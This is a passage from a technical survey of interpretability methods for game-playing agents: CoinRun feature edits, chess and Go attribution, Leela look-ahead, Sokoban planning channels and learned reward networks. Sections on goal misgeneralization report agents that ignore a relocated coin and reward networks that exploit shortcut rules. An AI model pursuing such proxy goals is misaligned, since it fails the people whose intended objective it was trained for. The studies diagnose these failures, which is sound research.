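instead of the activations a. If v = (1, 0, 0) and a = (4, 1, 2), the next layer receives (0, 1, 2). Since the real directions were nearly one-hot, the edit came close to disconnecting a single channel. It affects both the policy and the value estimate, because the two share this layer.

The team ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed:

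| Network and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature deleted | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature deleted | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Deleting the buzzsaw feature made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged. Deleting the feature for left-moving enemies had no effect on buzzsaw collisions, so each edit serves as a control for the other. Deleting the enemy feature also raised the number of levels in which the agent hit a right-moving enemy from 12 to 97, far more than chance would produce. The team notes that enemies can change direction, so the agent may have missed some of them while they were still moving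 left.

This is stronger evidence than most of the saliency studies of agents offer, because the label "buzzsaw" implied a specific change in behaviour, and this prediction held over thousands of levels. The edit is also fairly natural. The buzzsaw channel is presumably near zero on frames without buzzsaws, so setting it to zero gives the later layers input close to what they would get from an ordinary frame.

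The last row of the table shows how much the feature leaves out. When buzzsaws were invisible, the original agent hit one on 32.20% of levels. If that counts as complete blindness, deleting the feature made the agent

(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 39%

blind. The team briefly tried repeating the edit with further directions, but could not get much beyond 50% without damaging the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore detect buzzsaws in other ways too. One candidate is a feature that the NMF on activations had found, which responded to both buzzsaws and platforms. Deleting that would presumably also affect how the agent handles platforms.

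The contributions always add up to V(x) − F(0), but a decomposition can still understate an object's importance. Some of the buzzsaw's effect, for example, may appear under another feature's name or in the residual, the interface's label for whatever the chosen directions miss. The buzzsaw feature is part of how the agent avoids buzzsaws, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the only part.

### Concentrated contributions and unexpected signs

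Contributions were concentrated in very few places. In one example frame, the ten largest combinations of position and feature made up more than 80% of the total absolute contribution. The team thinks this may be because the network recognizes objects from small groups of pixels. They blurred the contributions over nearby positions so viewers could judge their size from the coloured area, though this made their locations less precise.

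The signs were usually as expected, positive for coins and negative for enemies, but there were exceptions. Within the same frame, the buzzsaw feature was positive at one position and negative at the position next to it. The team suspects that when objects or pixels always appear together, the network can divide the credit between them in odd ways. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network can add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, and it will behave the same on every normal level either way.

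A negative score for the wall would be faithful to the second network, because deleting the wall would raise that network's value estimate. But it would be wrong to infer that the network treats walls as dangerous.

The decomposition was least reliable on unusual frames, which are the ones someone using the interface to investigate a strange event would need to examine. In the frame where the agent's character set off the buzzsaw feature, most features had large positive and negative contributions at once, and the team could not explain why. On such frames, the NMF directions also often missed a significant part of the contributions. This could be because the factorization gives every frame equal weight, so a few rare frames have little influence on which directions it finds.

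### The diversity hypothesis

The third layer detects the same objects that the level generator rearranges. The low-level graphics and the rules of the game hardly vary, and the features at those levels of abstraction were hard to interpret. The team therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis: a network tends to learn interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as objects, if and only if that level varies enough in training.

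The argument for "only if" is that a network trained on data with little variety can memorize it, and so doesn't need to learn features that generalize. The team regards "if" as a rule of thumb, because a network won't learn a feature that is irrelevant to its task, however much the feature varies.

They tested the hypothesis by varying the number of training levels, with two training runs for each number. Two researchers then judged eight features of each network without being told how many levels it had trained on. The researchers considered whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its contributions to the value made sense. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the first run, then the second.

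| Training levels | New levels completed | Features interpretable, rater 1 | Features interpretable, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62%, 64% | 52.5%, 15% | 8.75%, 3.75% |
| 300 | 67%, 68% | 22.5%, 13.75% | 8.75%, 6.25% |
| 1,000 | 75%, 73% | 11.25%, 15% | 10%, 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90%, 90% | 45%, 23.75% | 26.25%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 98%, 97% | 90%, 53.75% | 56.25%, 72.5% |
| 30,000 | 99%, 99% | 75%, 90% | 90%, 83.75% |
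| 100,000 | 99%, 99% | 91.25%, 96.25% | 70%, 77.5% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so their performance differed only on new levels. Both raters judged far more features to be interpretable in networks trained on at least 10,000 levels than in those trained on 1,000 or fewer. They sometimes disagreed widely about individual networks. For one network trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75%.

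The team calls the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The raters were not completely blind. A network trained on few levels memorizes how long each level takes, so its value estimate rises smoothly, and the raters could see this in the interface. The raters also stopped once they thought the trend was clear, which favours the result they expected.

The scoring rule can also give a low score to a faithful account of a network. A feature lost marks if the value depended on background objects, but a network that has memorized its levels may use the background to work out where it is. The experiment therefore partly measures whether networks use the objects a person would use, which is close to measuring whether they generalize.

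As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) provides some indirect evidence by training networks to predict CoinRun's reward from nearly 10,000 recorded games. Whether the agent reaches the coin depends on the distance between them, which varies constantly during play. Filan tested for this distance with linear probes, linear models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. On frames with the coin in view, the best probe of one network had a mean squared error of 0.86, compared with 1.83 for always guessing the average. The network therefore had some information about distance, but no precise linear representation of it.

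Filan then tried a simpler task, in which networks were trained to estimate the average distance between dots of the same colour. The dots were placed at random, so the data were highly varied in this respect. The best probe still had about half the error of always guessing the average. This counts against the "if" part of the hypothesis, at least for features that a linear probe can find. But these networks had not learned their task very well, and distance may be harder for a convolutional network to represent than the presence of a coin.

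*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) reports that the maps for a CoinRun agent trained on only ten levels settle on platform edges and collectibles. This would be surprising if the hypothesis were right, but a visual impression of a few maps is too weak to count against it.

### Moving the coin

The CoinRun generator always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable place. The agents still avoided hazards competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The CoinRun team's published network did the same, although the interface had shown its coin feature as a favorable sign.

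Success rates alone can hide this failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin on 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Langosco and colleagues likewise found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than expected for a policy that could not see it. The coin may have influenced the agents' behavior slightly.

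Some of the same researchers applied the interface to games in which the coin had been moved. The coin generally no longer contributed positively to the value. When they recomputed the features from these games, the clean coin feature disappeared. Several features had coins among their strongest examples, often together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none seemed to detect coins regardless of the surroundings.

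The researchers considered these results somewhat inconclusive. The levels with moved coins came from a later version of the game without the speed squares, so the frames differed from the training frames in more than the coin's position. The researchers also used the new games both to choose the directions and to measure their contributions, so the original coin direction might still have had a small positive contribution but been too weak for NMF to select. Measuring the contributions of the original directions on the new games would have settled this. Another useful check would have been whether the coin channel responded less to a moved coin or responded as before but had less effect on the value.

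The example of the coin and the wall shows why a positive score on normal levels could not have predicted what would happen. Here are four ways a network could add 2% when both come into view:

| Rule | Score for the coin on a normal level | Effect of a coin without the wall | Effect of the wall without a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for each | +1% | +1% | +1% |
| 3% for the coin, −1% for the wall | +3% | +3% | −1% |
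| 2% for the wall | 0 | 0 | +2% |
| 2% only if both are present | +1% | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients give the coin the same score under the first and last rules, because they divide the effect of a combination equally between its two parts. But a coin on its own raises the value under the first rule and has no effect under the last. Normal play cannot distinguish the two rules.

Langosco and colleagues measured the value more directly on their own agents by comparing the average value estimate on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This resembles the third rule. Their gradient saliency maps supported the same conclusion less clearly, highlighting the end wall at least as much as the coin. The signs in those maps were hard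 to interpret, sometimes suggesting that buzzsaws were good for the agent, so the researchers used only the size of the scores.

### Does the agent pursue what its value estimate depends on?

A positive contribution from the coin means that the coin raises the network's estimate of success. It doesn't show that the agent is heading for the coin, because the agent may choose its actions without using the coin at all.

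In CoinRun the value estimate and the policy are separate outputs, and the agent does not use the value estimate when it acts. Langosco and colleagues showed that the two can reflect different goals. They changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The value estimate was highest when the agent was touching the left side of the wall. If the policy had been to reach that position, the agent would have stopped there or come back. Instead it walked through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The value estimate had come to depend on the wall, but the policy was simply to move right, which even an accurate analysis of the value estimate could not have revealed.

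The CoinRun team could have explained the policy's outputs in the same way, which would have come closer to answering the question. But the coin and the wall appear together on a normal level, so even a faithful explanation of one action would not separate their effects. The deletion test might have helped if the team had applied it to the coin feature as well as to hazards. An agent that needs the coin feature to finish levels should fail more often without it, whereas one that simply runs right should do about as well as before.

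Moving the coin tests more directly whether the agent pursues it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses such interventions to define intention. Roughly, an agent follows a policy in order to get the coin if it would stop following that policy once the coin was available anyway. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the standard agent, it continued to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course, so by this definition it intended to get the coin.

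Relatively little variety was enough to produce that second kind of agent. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere. These results support one part of the diversity hypothesis, that networks need variety to separate two things. They also show a danger in judging features by how interpretable they look. The CoinRun team's coin feature looked clean because every coin in the data was in its usual place.

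Even if an agent pursues an object, attribution may not show which of the object's properties matters. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. A saliency map from training could have highlighted the yellow line without showing that colour mattered more than shape.

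### Later work on Procgen agents

CoinRun later became part of Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Researchers have since tried other methods of decomposing agents trained on these games. Two of these methods change the network to make it easier to decompose.

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) replaces the usual activation function with a product of two linear functions. Such a unit computes (w·x)(u·x), and one can always rewrite this as a weighted sum of squares along fixed directions called eigenvectors. For the simplest product,

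x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

If both inputs are 1, the first term contributes 1 and the second 0, so a single direction explains the whole output. The directions come from the weights alone, so there is no need to choose frames for the factorization, which complicated the moved-coin analysis. The modified network matched an ordinary one on four Procgen games (Maze, Heist, Plunder and DodgeBall), so the change does not seem to reduce performance much. To name the directions, the paper proposes training a probe for a concept and finding the eigenvectors related to it. The probe needs labelled frames, so a probe for "coin" trained on normal CoinRun levels could still respond to the wall.

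*Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) uses a coarser decomposition that assigns each moment of play to one of eight clusters. A module trained together with the agent compresses the network's activations to two numbers and finds the nearest of eight learned points. The policy also receives the cluster's number, so the clusters can influence the agent's actions as well as describe them. Agents with this module performed about as well as ordinary ones.

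Fifteen people watched clips from the clusters and rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the clips matched their descriptions. The average was 4.2 for Ninja, a game in which the agent jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom at the far right. One cluster was described as the agent moving to the right edge and touching the mushroom. But Zhang and colleagues found that the agent entered this cluster when the right-hand wall appeared, whether or not a mushroom was visible. In one game with the wall in view but no mushroom, the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time and stayed in that cluster throughout.

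They found a similar dependence in Jumper, where the agent uses a radar display to look for a carrot. They suspected that some clusters depended only on the radar, so they erased the carrot from a frame, and the frame stayed in the same cluster. One edited frame is much weaker evidence than 10,000 levels. But in both games, the description mentioned the object that earns the reward, while the cluster depended on something that usually accompanies it. The high ratings did not reveal this, because people who see the mushroom and the wall together can't tell which one matters.

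## Explaining moves in chess, Go and Sokoban networks

A board position is easier to edit than a frame from a platform game. Researchers can remove a chess piece and have the agent re-evaluate the position, without having to choose a blur, a grey square or random noise to replace it. But removing even one piece, such as a knight, changes the balance of material, the squares under attack and the legal moves, so it usually affects the value of every move.

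A good move also often depends on a later one that the board doesn't yet show. Finding out whether a network has computed that move requires looking at its activations.

### Removing one piece at a time

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, receives a position as a stack of 8-by-8 grids, one for each kind of piece, with a 1 where such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) measured how each unit's activation varied with each input over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. They did not use gradients because the network had never received values between 0 and 1 in these grids. However, their method can pick out inputs that don't affect a unit. For one early unit that responds to pieces on d3, e3 and f3, the results also show rooks on a1 and a8, far outside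 the area of the board that feeds into the unit, because the pattern occurs mostly in openings, when the rooks are still in their corners.

Removing whole pieces avoids giving the network a fraction of a piece, but it can make the position illegal. If it is White's turn and a black knight shields the black king from a white rook, removing the knight leaves Black in check on White's move, which cannot happen in a game. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) skips any removal that makes the position illegal, so its method can't score that knight, even if the pin is the whole reason for White's move. It also can't score an empty square, although an open file often makes a rook move strong.

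### The SARFA score

Puri and colleagues designed their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), to explain one chosen move, â. It makes two demands of an important piece:

- Removing the piece should hurt â more than it hurts the other moves. White's queen may have no part in a tactic, yet losing it lowers the value of everything White can do.
- Removing it should not rearrange the other moves among themselves. Taking away a black pawn may create a strong alternative for White, but that reveals more about the alternative than about â.

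For the first demand, SARFA converts the Q-values in position s into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, â) = e^Q(s, â) / Σₐ e^Q(s, a).

Let s₋ be the position without the piece. The effect on the chosen move is

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s₋, â).

If the removal lowers every Q-value by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0. For the second demand, SARFA leaves out â, computes the shares of the remaining moves before and after the removal, and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the two. It turns this into a similarity,

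K = 1 / (1 + D),

which is 1 if the other moves keep their relative standing and falls toward 0 as they change. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

An ordinary average would be unsuitable because it would give the uninvolved queen, which has Δp = 0 and K = 1, a score of 0.5 instead of the 0 that the harmonic mean gives.

Suppose White has three moves with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 and plays the first. That move's share is 67%. The table shows the effect of removing each of three pieces. It compares the SARFA score with the object masking score, which is the drop in the chosen move's own Q-value.

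| Piece removed | New Q-values | Drop in Q of chosen move | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White queen | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White knight that supports the move | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Black pawn that blocks the third move | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

SARFA corrects the score for the queen but does less well with the pawn, whose removal leaves the chosen move exactly as good as before. K lowers the pawn's score only a little from the 0.59 it would get without the second requirement. K can't do much more with three moves, because D reaches only 1.31 here even if the third move's share rises to 100%. Real positions have dozens of legal moves, and one that starts with a share of 1% can raise D to about 4.6 and lower K to 0.18.

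The scores also depend on the unit of Q. If one move is a pawn better than another, their shares are 73% and 27% when Q is measured in pawns, but practically 100% and 0% when it is measured in hundredths of a pawn.

### Chess players as judges

Puri and colleagues asked three strong players, rated above 2200, to mark the pieces that mattered for the only correct move in each of 100 puzzles, and counted a piece as important if a majority marked it. SARFA's scores separated important pieces from the others with an area under the curve of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen important piece scores higher than a randomly chosen other piece 92% of the time. The figure stayed the same when the researchers first removed a random piece that the experts considered unimportant.

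They also gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, with or without a saliency map:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Occlusion map of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Object masking | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players solved fewer than half as many puzzles with the object-masking maps as with no map, although the paper describes these maps as marginally better than none.

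Neither test measures faithfulness to a neural network. Both used Stockfish 10, which searches ahead and evaluates positions with handwritten rules. Stockfish and the experts nearly always solve such puzzles, so a map of what Stockfish depends on should resemble a map of what matters in the position. A network might find the same move for a poor reason, and then a faithful map would not match the experts' judgment.

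Puri and colleagues offer only examples as evidence that SARFA works on networks. In one Go position, SARFA marked a group of four white stones and the black stones that might help capture them, while the occlusion map marked almost every stone on the board. Huber and colleagues' Atari comparison gives some independent support, since SARFA was the only method they tested that did not regularly highlight the score display.

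### What AlphaZero's layers contain

McGrath and colleagues also applied non-negative matrix factorization to AlphaZero's network, which has 20 blocks, each with 256 channels for every square of the board. They extracted 36 factors per block, or 720 in total. Unlike the CoinRun team, they factorized activations rather than contributions, so a large factor need not have much influence on the move.

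Several early factors were easy to interpret. One in the first block represented diagonal moves toward the upper right, but only up to three squares away. Each convolution passes information only between adjacent squares, so the network needs several blocks to trace a bishop's path across the board. A factor in the third block represented how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Another appeared to mark good moves for the current player, including the capture of an undefended queen.

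Most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained, though the paper gives no count. McGrath and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen the wrong number of factors, that activations in later blocks may no longer correspond to the board squares at the same positions, or that some factors are too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier factors. They regard even the readable factors as provisional until someone tests them, ideally by changing the input.

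McGrath and colleagues also trained probes for known chess concepts. Each concept is a value computed from the position, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Some came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, and they wrote another 116 themselves. The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation had an r² above 0.75 from the tenth block onward, once the network had trained for 64,000 of its million steps. An r² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

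In all 12 of the extreme errors where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for such a capture because Stockfish's search will find it, but AlphaZero's network benefits from predicting it. Another probe could detect whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move, and it was more accurate in later layers.

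A successful probe shows that one can read a concept from the activations, but the network may not use that concept, or the probe may have detected something that merely accompanies it. Testing this by changing the position is difficult because chess concepts are entangled. If a queen is pinned to its king, moving it out of danger exposes the king to check. Editing the activations instead would test whether the network uses them, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this may put the network in a state far from any that occurred in training. They did not run such a test on AlphaZero.

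Probes also find only concepts that someone has already defined. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead extracted directions from AlphaZero without labels and kept those that another AI agent could learn and that were missing from human games. Four top grandmasters then studied puzzles built from these directions. This is one way to look for features that have no name, although it too considered only linear directions.

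### Sparse autoencoders with an answer key

If nobody can interpret a factor, either the method has missed the network's real units or people have failed to recognize them. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, chose networks for which part of the answer is known. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models that had learned from transcripts of chess and Othello games. Such a model reads only a list of moves, so it has to infer where the pieces are. The moves and the rules together determine the true board, so researchers can check whether a feature matches a fact such as "there is a knight on f3".

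Suppose a knight is on f3 in 300 of 1,000 positions, and a feature is active in 100 positions, 90 of which have the knight on f3. The feature's precision is 90% but its recall is only 30%, which gives an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.45. Someone who looked only at the positions where the feature was active would call it a knight detector, and would not see the 210 positions where the knight is on f3 but the feature is inactive.

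Karvonen and colleagues used scores based on board facts to develop a new method for training autoencoders. The method also improved the older scores that don't require labels. Checking against known board facts is valuable because, as Korznikov and colleagues found, autoencoders with random parts can do nearly as well as trained ones on common measures.

Board games may be an unusually hard case for sparse methods. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that in some layers of an Othello model with 128-number activations, the average number of features active at once approached 128. A decomposition with that many active features is hardly easier to read than the original activations. Comparable work on a language model needed 10 to 20 features for a layer of 512 numbers. The Othello model probably needs more because it must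 keep track of many of the board's 64 squares at once.

Facts about the current board also can't reveal whether a feature represents a move that the network expects to make later.

### Finding a move two turns ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, describe a puzzle in which White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third move.

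A saliency map gives one number for each square of the current board. It might highlight a rook, but the number doesn't show whether the rook matters because of what it guards now or because it will give checkmate later. The square where a future move ends is often still empty, so methods that score a square by removing its piece can't score it. A map that did score empty squares could show that h4 matters, but not which piece will move there or when.

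Jenner and colleagues looked for the third move in the network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero. They switched off the engine's search, so that any look-ahead had to happen within a single pass through the network. This network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares through 15 layers. That structure allowed them to use activation patching:

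1. Run the network on the puzzle.
2. Make a "corrupted" copy of the position with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoils the solution.
3. Run the network on the puzzle again, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the corrupted copy.
4. Record how far the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), fall.

They chose changes that strongly affected Leela but had little effect on a weaker network, to target whatever Leela does beyond simple pattern matching. Patching can test an empty square and show at which layer that square matters. The replacement activations come from another chess position rather than from a grey patch or a row of zeros, although combining them with the original position's other activations may still be unusual.

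In layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, excluding the corrupted square and the first move's destination, averaged only 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 appeared to carry information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting the connection between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Jenner and colleagues also found heads that follow the moves of particular pieces. Blocking the information that the relevant heads carried away from the third move's destination lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

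Patching shows that a square matters but not what the network stores there. A probe trained to find this out identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The probe and the interventions support each other, a kind of evidence the AlphaZero study lacked.

The result applies to 22,500 puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected because Leela solved them and the weaker network did not. In 83% of these puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

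Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by which moves share a destination and found that the importance of individual heads varied widely between groups. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent recaptured on the first move's destination square and the third move went to a different square. When all three moves had different destinations, patching any single head had little effect. A probe also detected some information about the fifth and seventh moves, though its accuracy for the seventh was low. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disturbing the squares of one line often switched the network's move to the other, which suggests that the network evaluates more than one continuation.

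### Correct moves that the last layers reject

A network can compute the right move and still play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read Leela's top-ranked move after every layer by switching off what the later layers add and passing the rest to the output. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final layer did not. About 46% of these puzzles led to checkmate, and 87% involved a sacrifice.

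The look-ahead was still working in these positions. The destination of the third move remained unusually important, and probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, Leela's own value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. Someone who used the look-ahead to predict Leela's move would therefore have been wrong.

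Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer cautious play, because it replaced the winning move with a quiet one in 68% of the forgotten puzzles. They estimated a direction in the activations that reduces Leela's response to the opponent's threats and added it at layer 13. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 that it had failed without the change and failed 129 that it had solved.

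Edits along random directions helped much less, so the choice of direction matters. However, with the edit, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so some of the improvement may come from making Leela bolder in general, regardless of what caused the original mistake. Sandmann and colleagues do not know exactly how the late layers implement this caution.

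### Reading and changing plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied an agent called DRC, a convolutional network with memory that runs its three layers three times before each action. Each layer has 32 channels for every square, and the agent was given no simulator to plan with.

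In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) decided against saliency maps because interpreting them can be subjective. They instead trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

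To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and added its direction for the required move at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used directions from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

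| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 56% success rate is less impressive than it appears because random edits also succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between probes. The edits to the third layer are much more convincing.

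Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) got a different result on hard levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, they changed the plan one square at a time and counted how often the agent's action changed to match. Their probe for the agent's direction had an F1 score of 72.3 out of 100, but editing along it changed the action in only 7.1% of cases. The probe for box directions scored 86.4, and editing along it changed the action in 49.3%. The agent-direction probe thus predicted behaviour well without giving much control over it, though the 7.1% can't be compared directly with the success rates of Bush and colleagues, who edited several squares repeatedly in levels made for the purpose.

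A later study of DRC, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), suggests why. It examined all 96 channels by hand and found that many hold the plan directly. For instance, a "box right" channel is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box right. The paper argues that the probes had mixed such channels with others that were only correlated with them.

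A two-channel example shows how this weakens an edit. Suppose channel p drives the action, and channel q always equals p but has no effect on the action. The probe 0.2p + 0.8q then predicts p perfectly. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 adds 0.29 to p and 1.18 to q, so most of the change goes to the channel with no effect. Editing p directly would add 1 to p.

In the real network, editing the box channels changed the action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. An edit counted as a success if it could move the agent in any alternative direction. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers also erased what the 59 plan channels had stored from the previous step, while letting them respond to the current screen, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 41.3% when they did the same to a random 37 of the plan channels,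 but by 10.5% for the 37 other channels, so the number of channels can't explain the difference.

A picture of these channels maps future moves onto the current board. It can do this because it shows the network's activations, with separate channels for each direction, rather than the importance of what is already on each square.

Because individual channels hold the plan, the weights between them show how the network builds it. Some weights extend a route forward from a box, and others extend it backward from a target. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase it. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 helped the agent, which had trained only on 10-by-10 levels, solve a 40-by-40 level.

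The 2024 study had found, with low confidence, no sign that the network compares complete plans by their value. The weights show a simpler mechanism, in which the channel with the stronger activation suppresses the other when two routes for a box compete. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

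## Saliency maps on learned reward functions

The studies of chess and Sokoban networks are about how an agent chooses its moves. Researchers can also study what the agent was rewarded for during training. A reward function learned from data can differ from what people intended, and an agent trained on it may then behave badly.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applied saliency maps to reward networks for gridworlds and Atari games. The maps showed which inputs the networks relied on, but they were poor predictors of how well an agent trained on those rewards would do.

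### Why read the reward?

The main argument for interpreting the reward function is that a goal is often simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. Michaud and colleagues borrow the example of a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict the turns but knows the destination. As agents become more capable, their policies will probably get harder to understand, while the goals people want them to pursue should stay about as complicated as they are now. However, this argument concerns the goals people intend, and a network that has learned a goal imperfectly may be more complicated than the goal itself.

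The usual alternative to saliency maps is to train an agent on the learned reward and watch how it behaves. If the agent does badly, the fault may lie in the reward or in the training, and an agent can do well even when the reward is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) gives the example of a user who likes state A best, then B, then C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

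Inspecting a reward function can't replace watching the agent, because an agent can fail to pursue a reward even when the reward is correct. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, for example, had trained on a correct reward.

Michaud and colleagues settled on three methods. For small images, they took the derivative of the reward with respect to every input of a transition, so one map covers the states before and after the move. For Atari screens, they used the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. The third method was to test the ideas the maps suggested on hand-made inputs. They say four other methods performed poorly: integrated gradients, Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM combined with guided backpropagation), DeepLIFT and Shapley values. They give no scores, so it is unclear whether these maps were unfaithful or only hard to read.

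### A reward for not seeing the goal

The first environment, CoinFlipGoal, shows an agent and a goal block in an 11-by-11 greyscale image. The goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The reward is 1 when the agent moves onto the goal and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues trained a network R(s, s′) to predict these rewards from an expert's transitions, with the true rewards as labels. Learning from true rewards is easier than learning from people's judgments, which are noisy and often biased.

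The true rule needs both images. It finds the goal in s and checks whether the agent covers that spot in s′, because the agent hides the goal once it stands on it. But the gradients were large for the pixels of s′ and very small for those of s, so the network had to be using some other rule. Since there is only one goal, it disappears from s′ exactly when the agent reaches it. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gives 0 if it sees a goal anywhere in s′ and 1 if it doesn't. Three hand-made transitions supported this:

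| Transition | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent reaches one | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent reaches one | 1 | large negative number |

The last result suggests that the output is more like 1 − n, where n is the number of visible goals, because a network that only checked for a visible goal would give 0 there. The saliency map narrowed the search to s′, but finding the rule required the hand-made inputs.

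This rule may also explain some of the trouble with integrated gradients. If the baseline is an empty grid, the network outputs about 1 both there and on a transition where the agent reaches the goal, so the scores for that transition have to add up to roughly zero.

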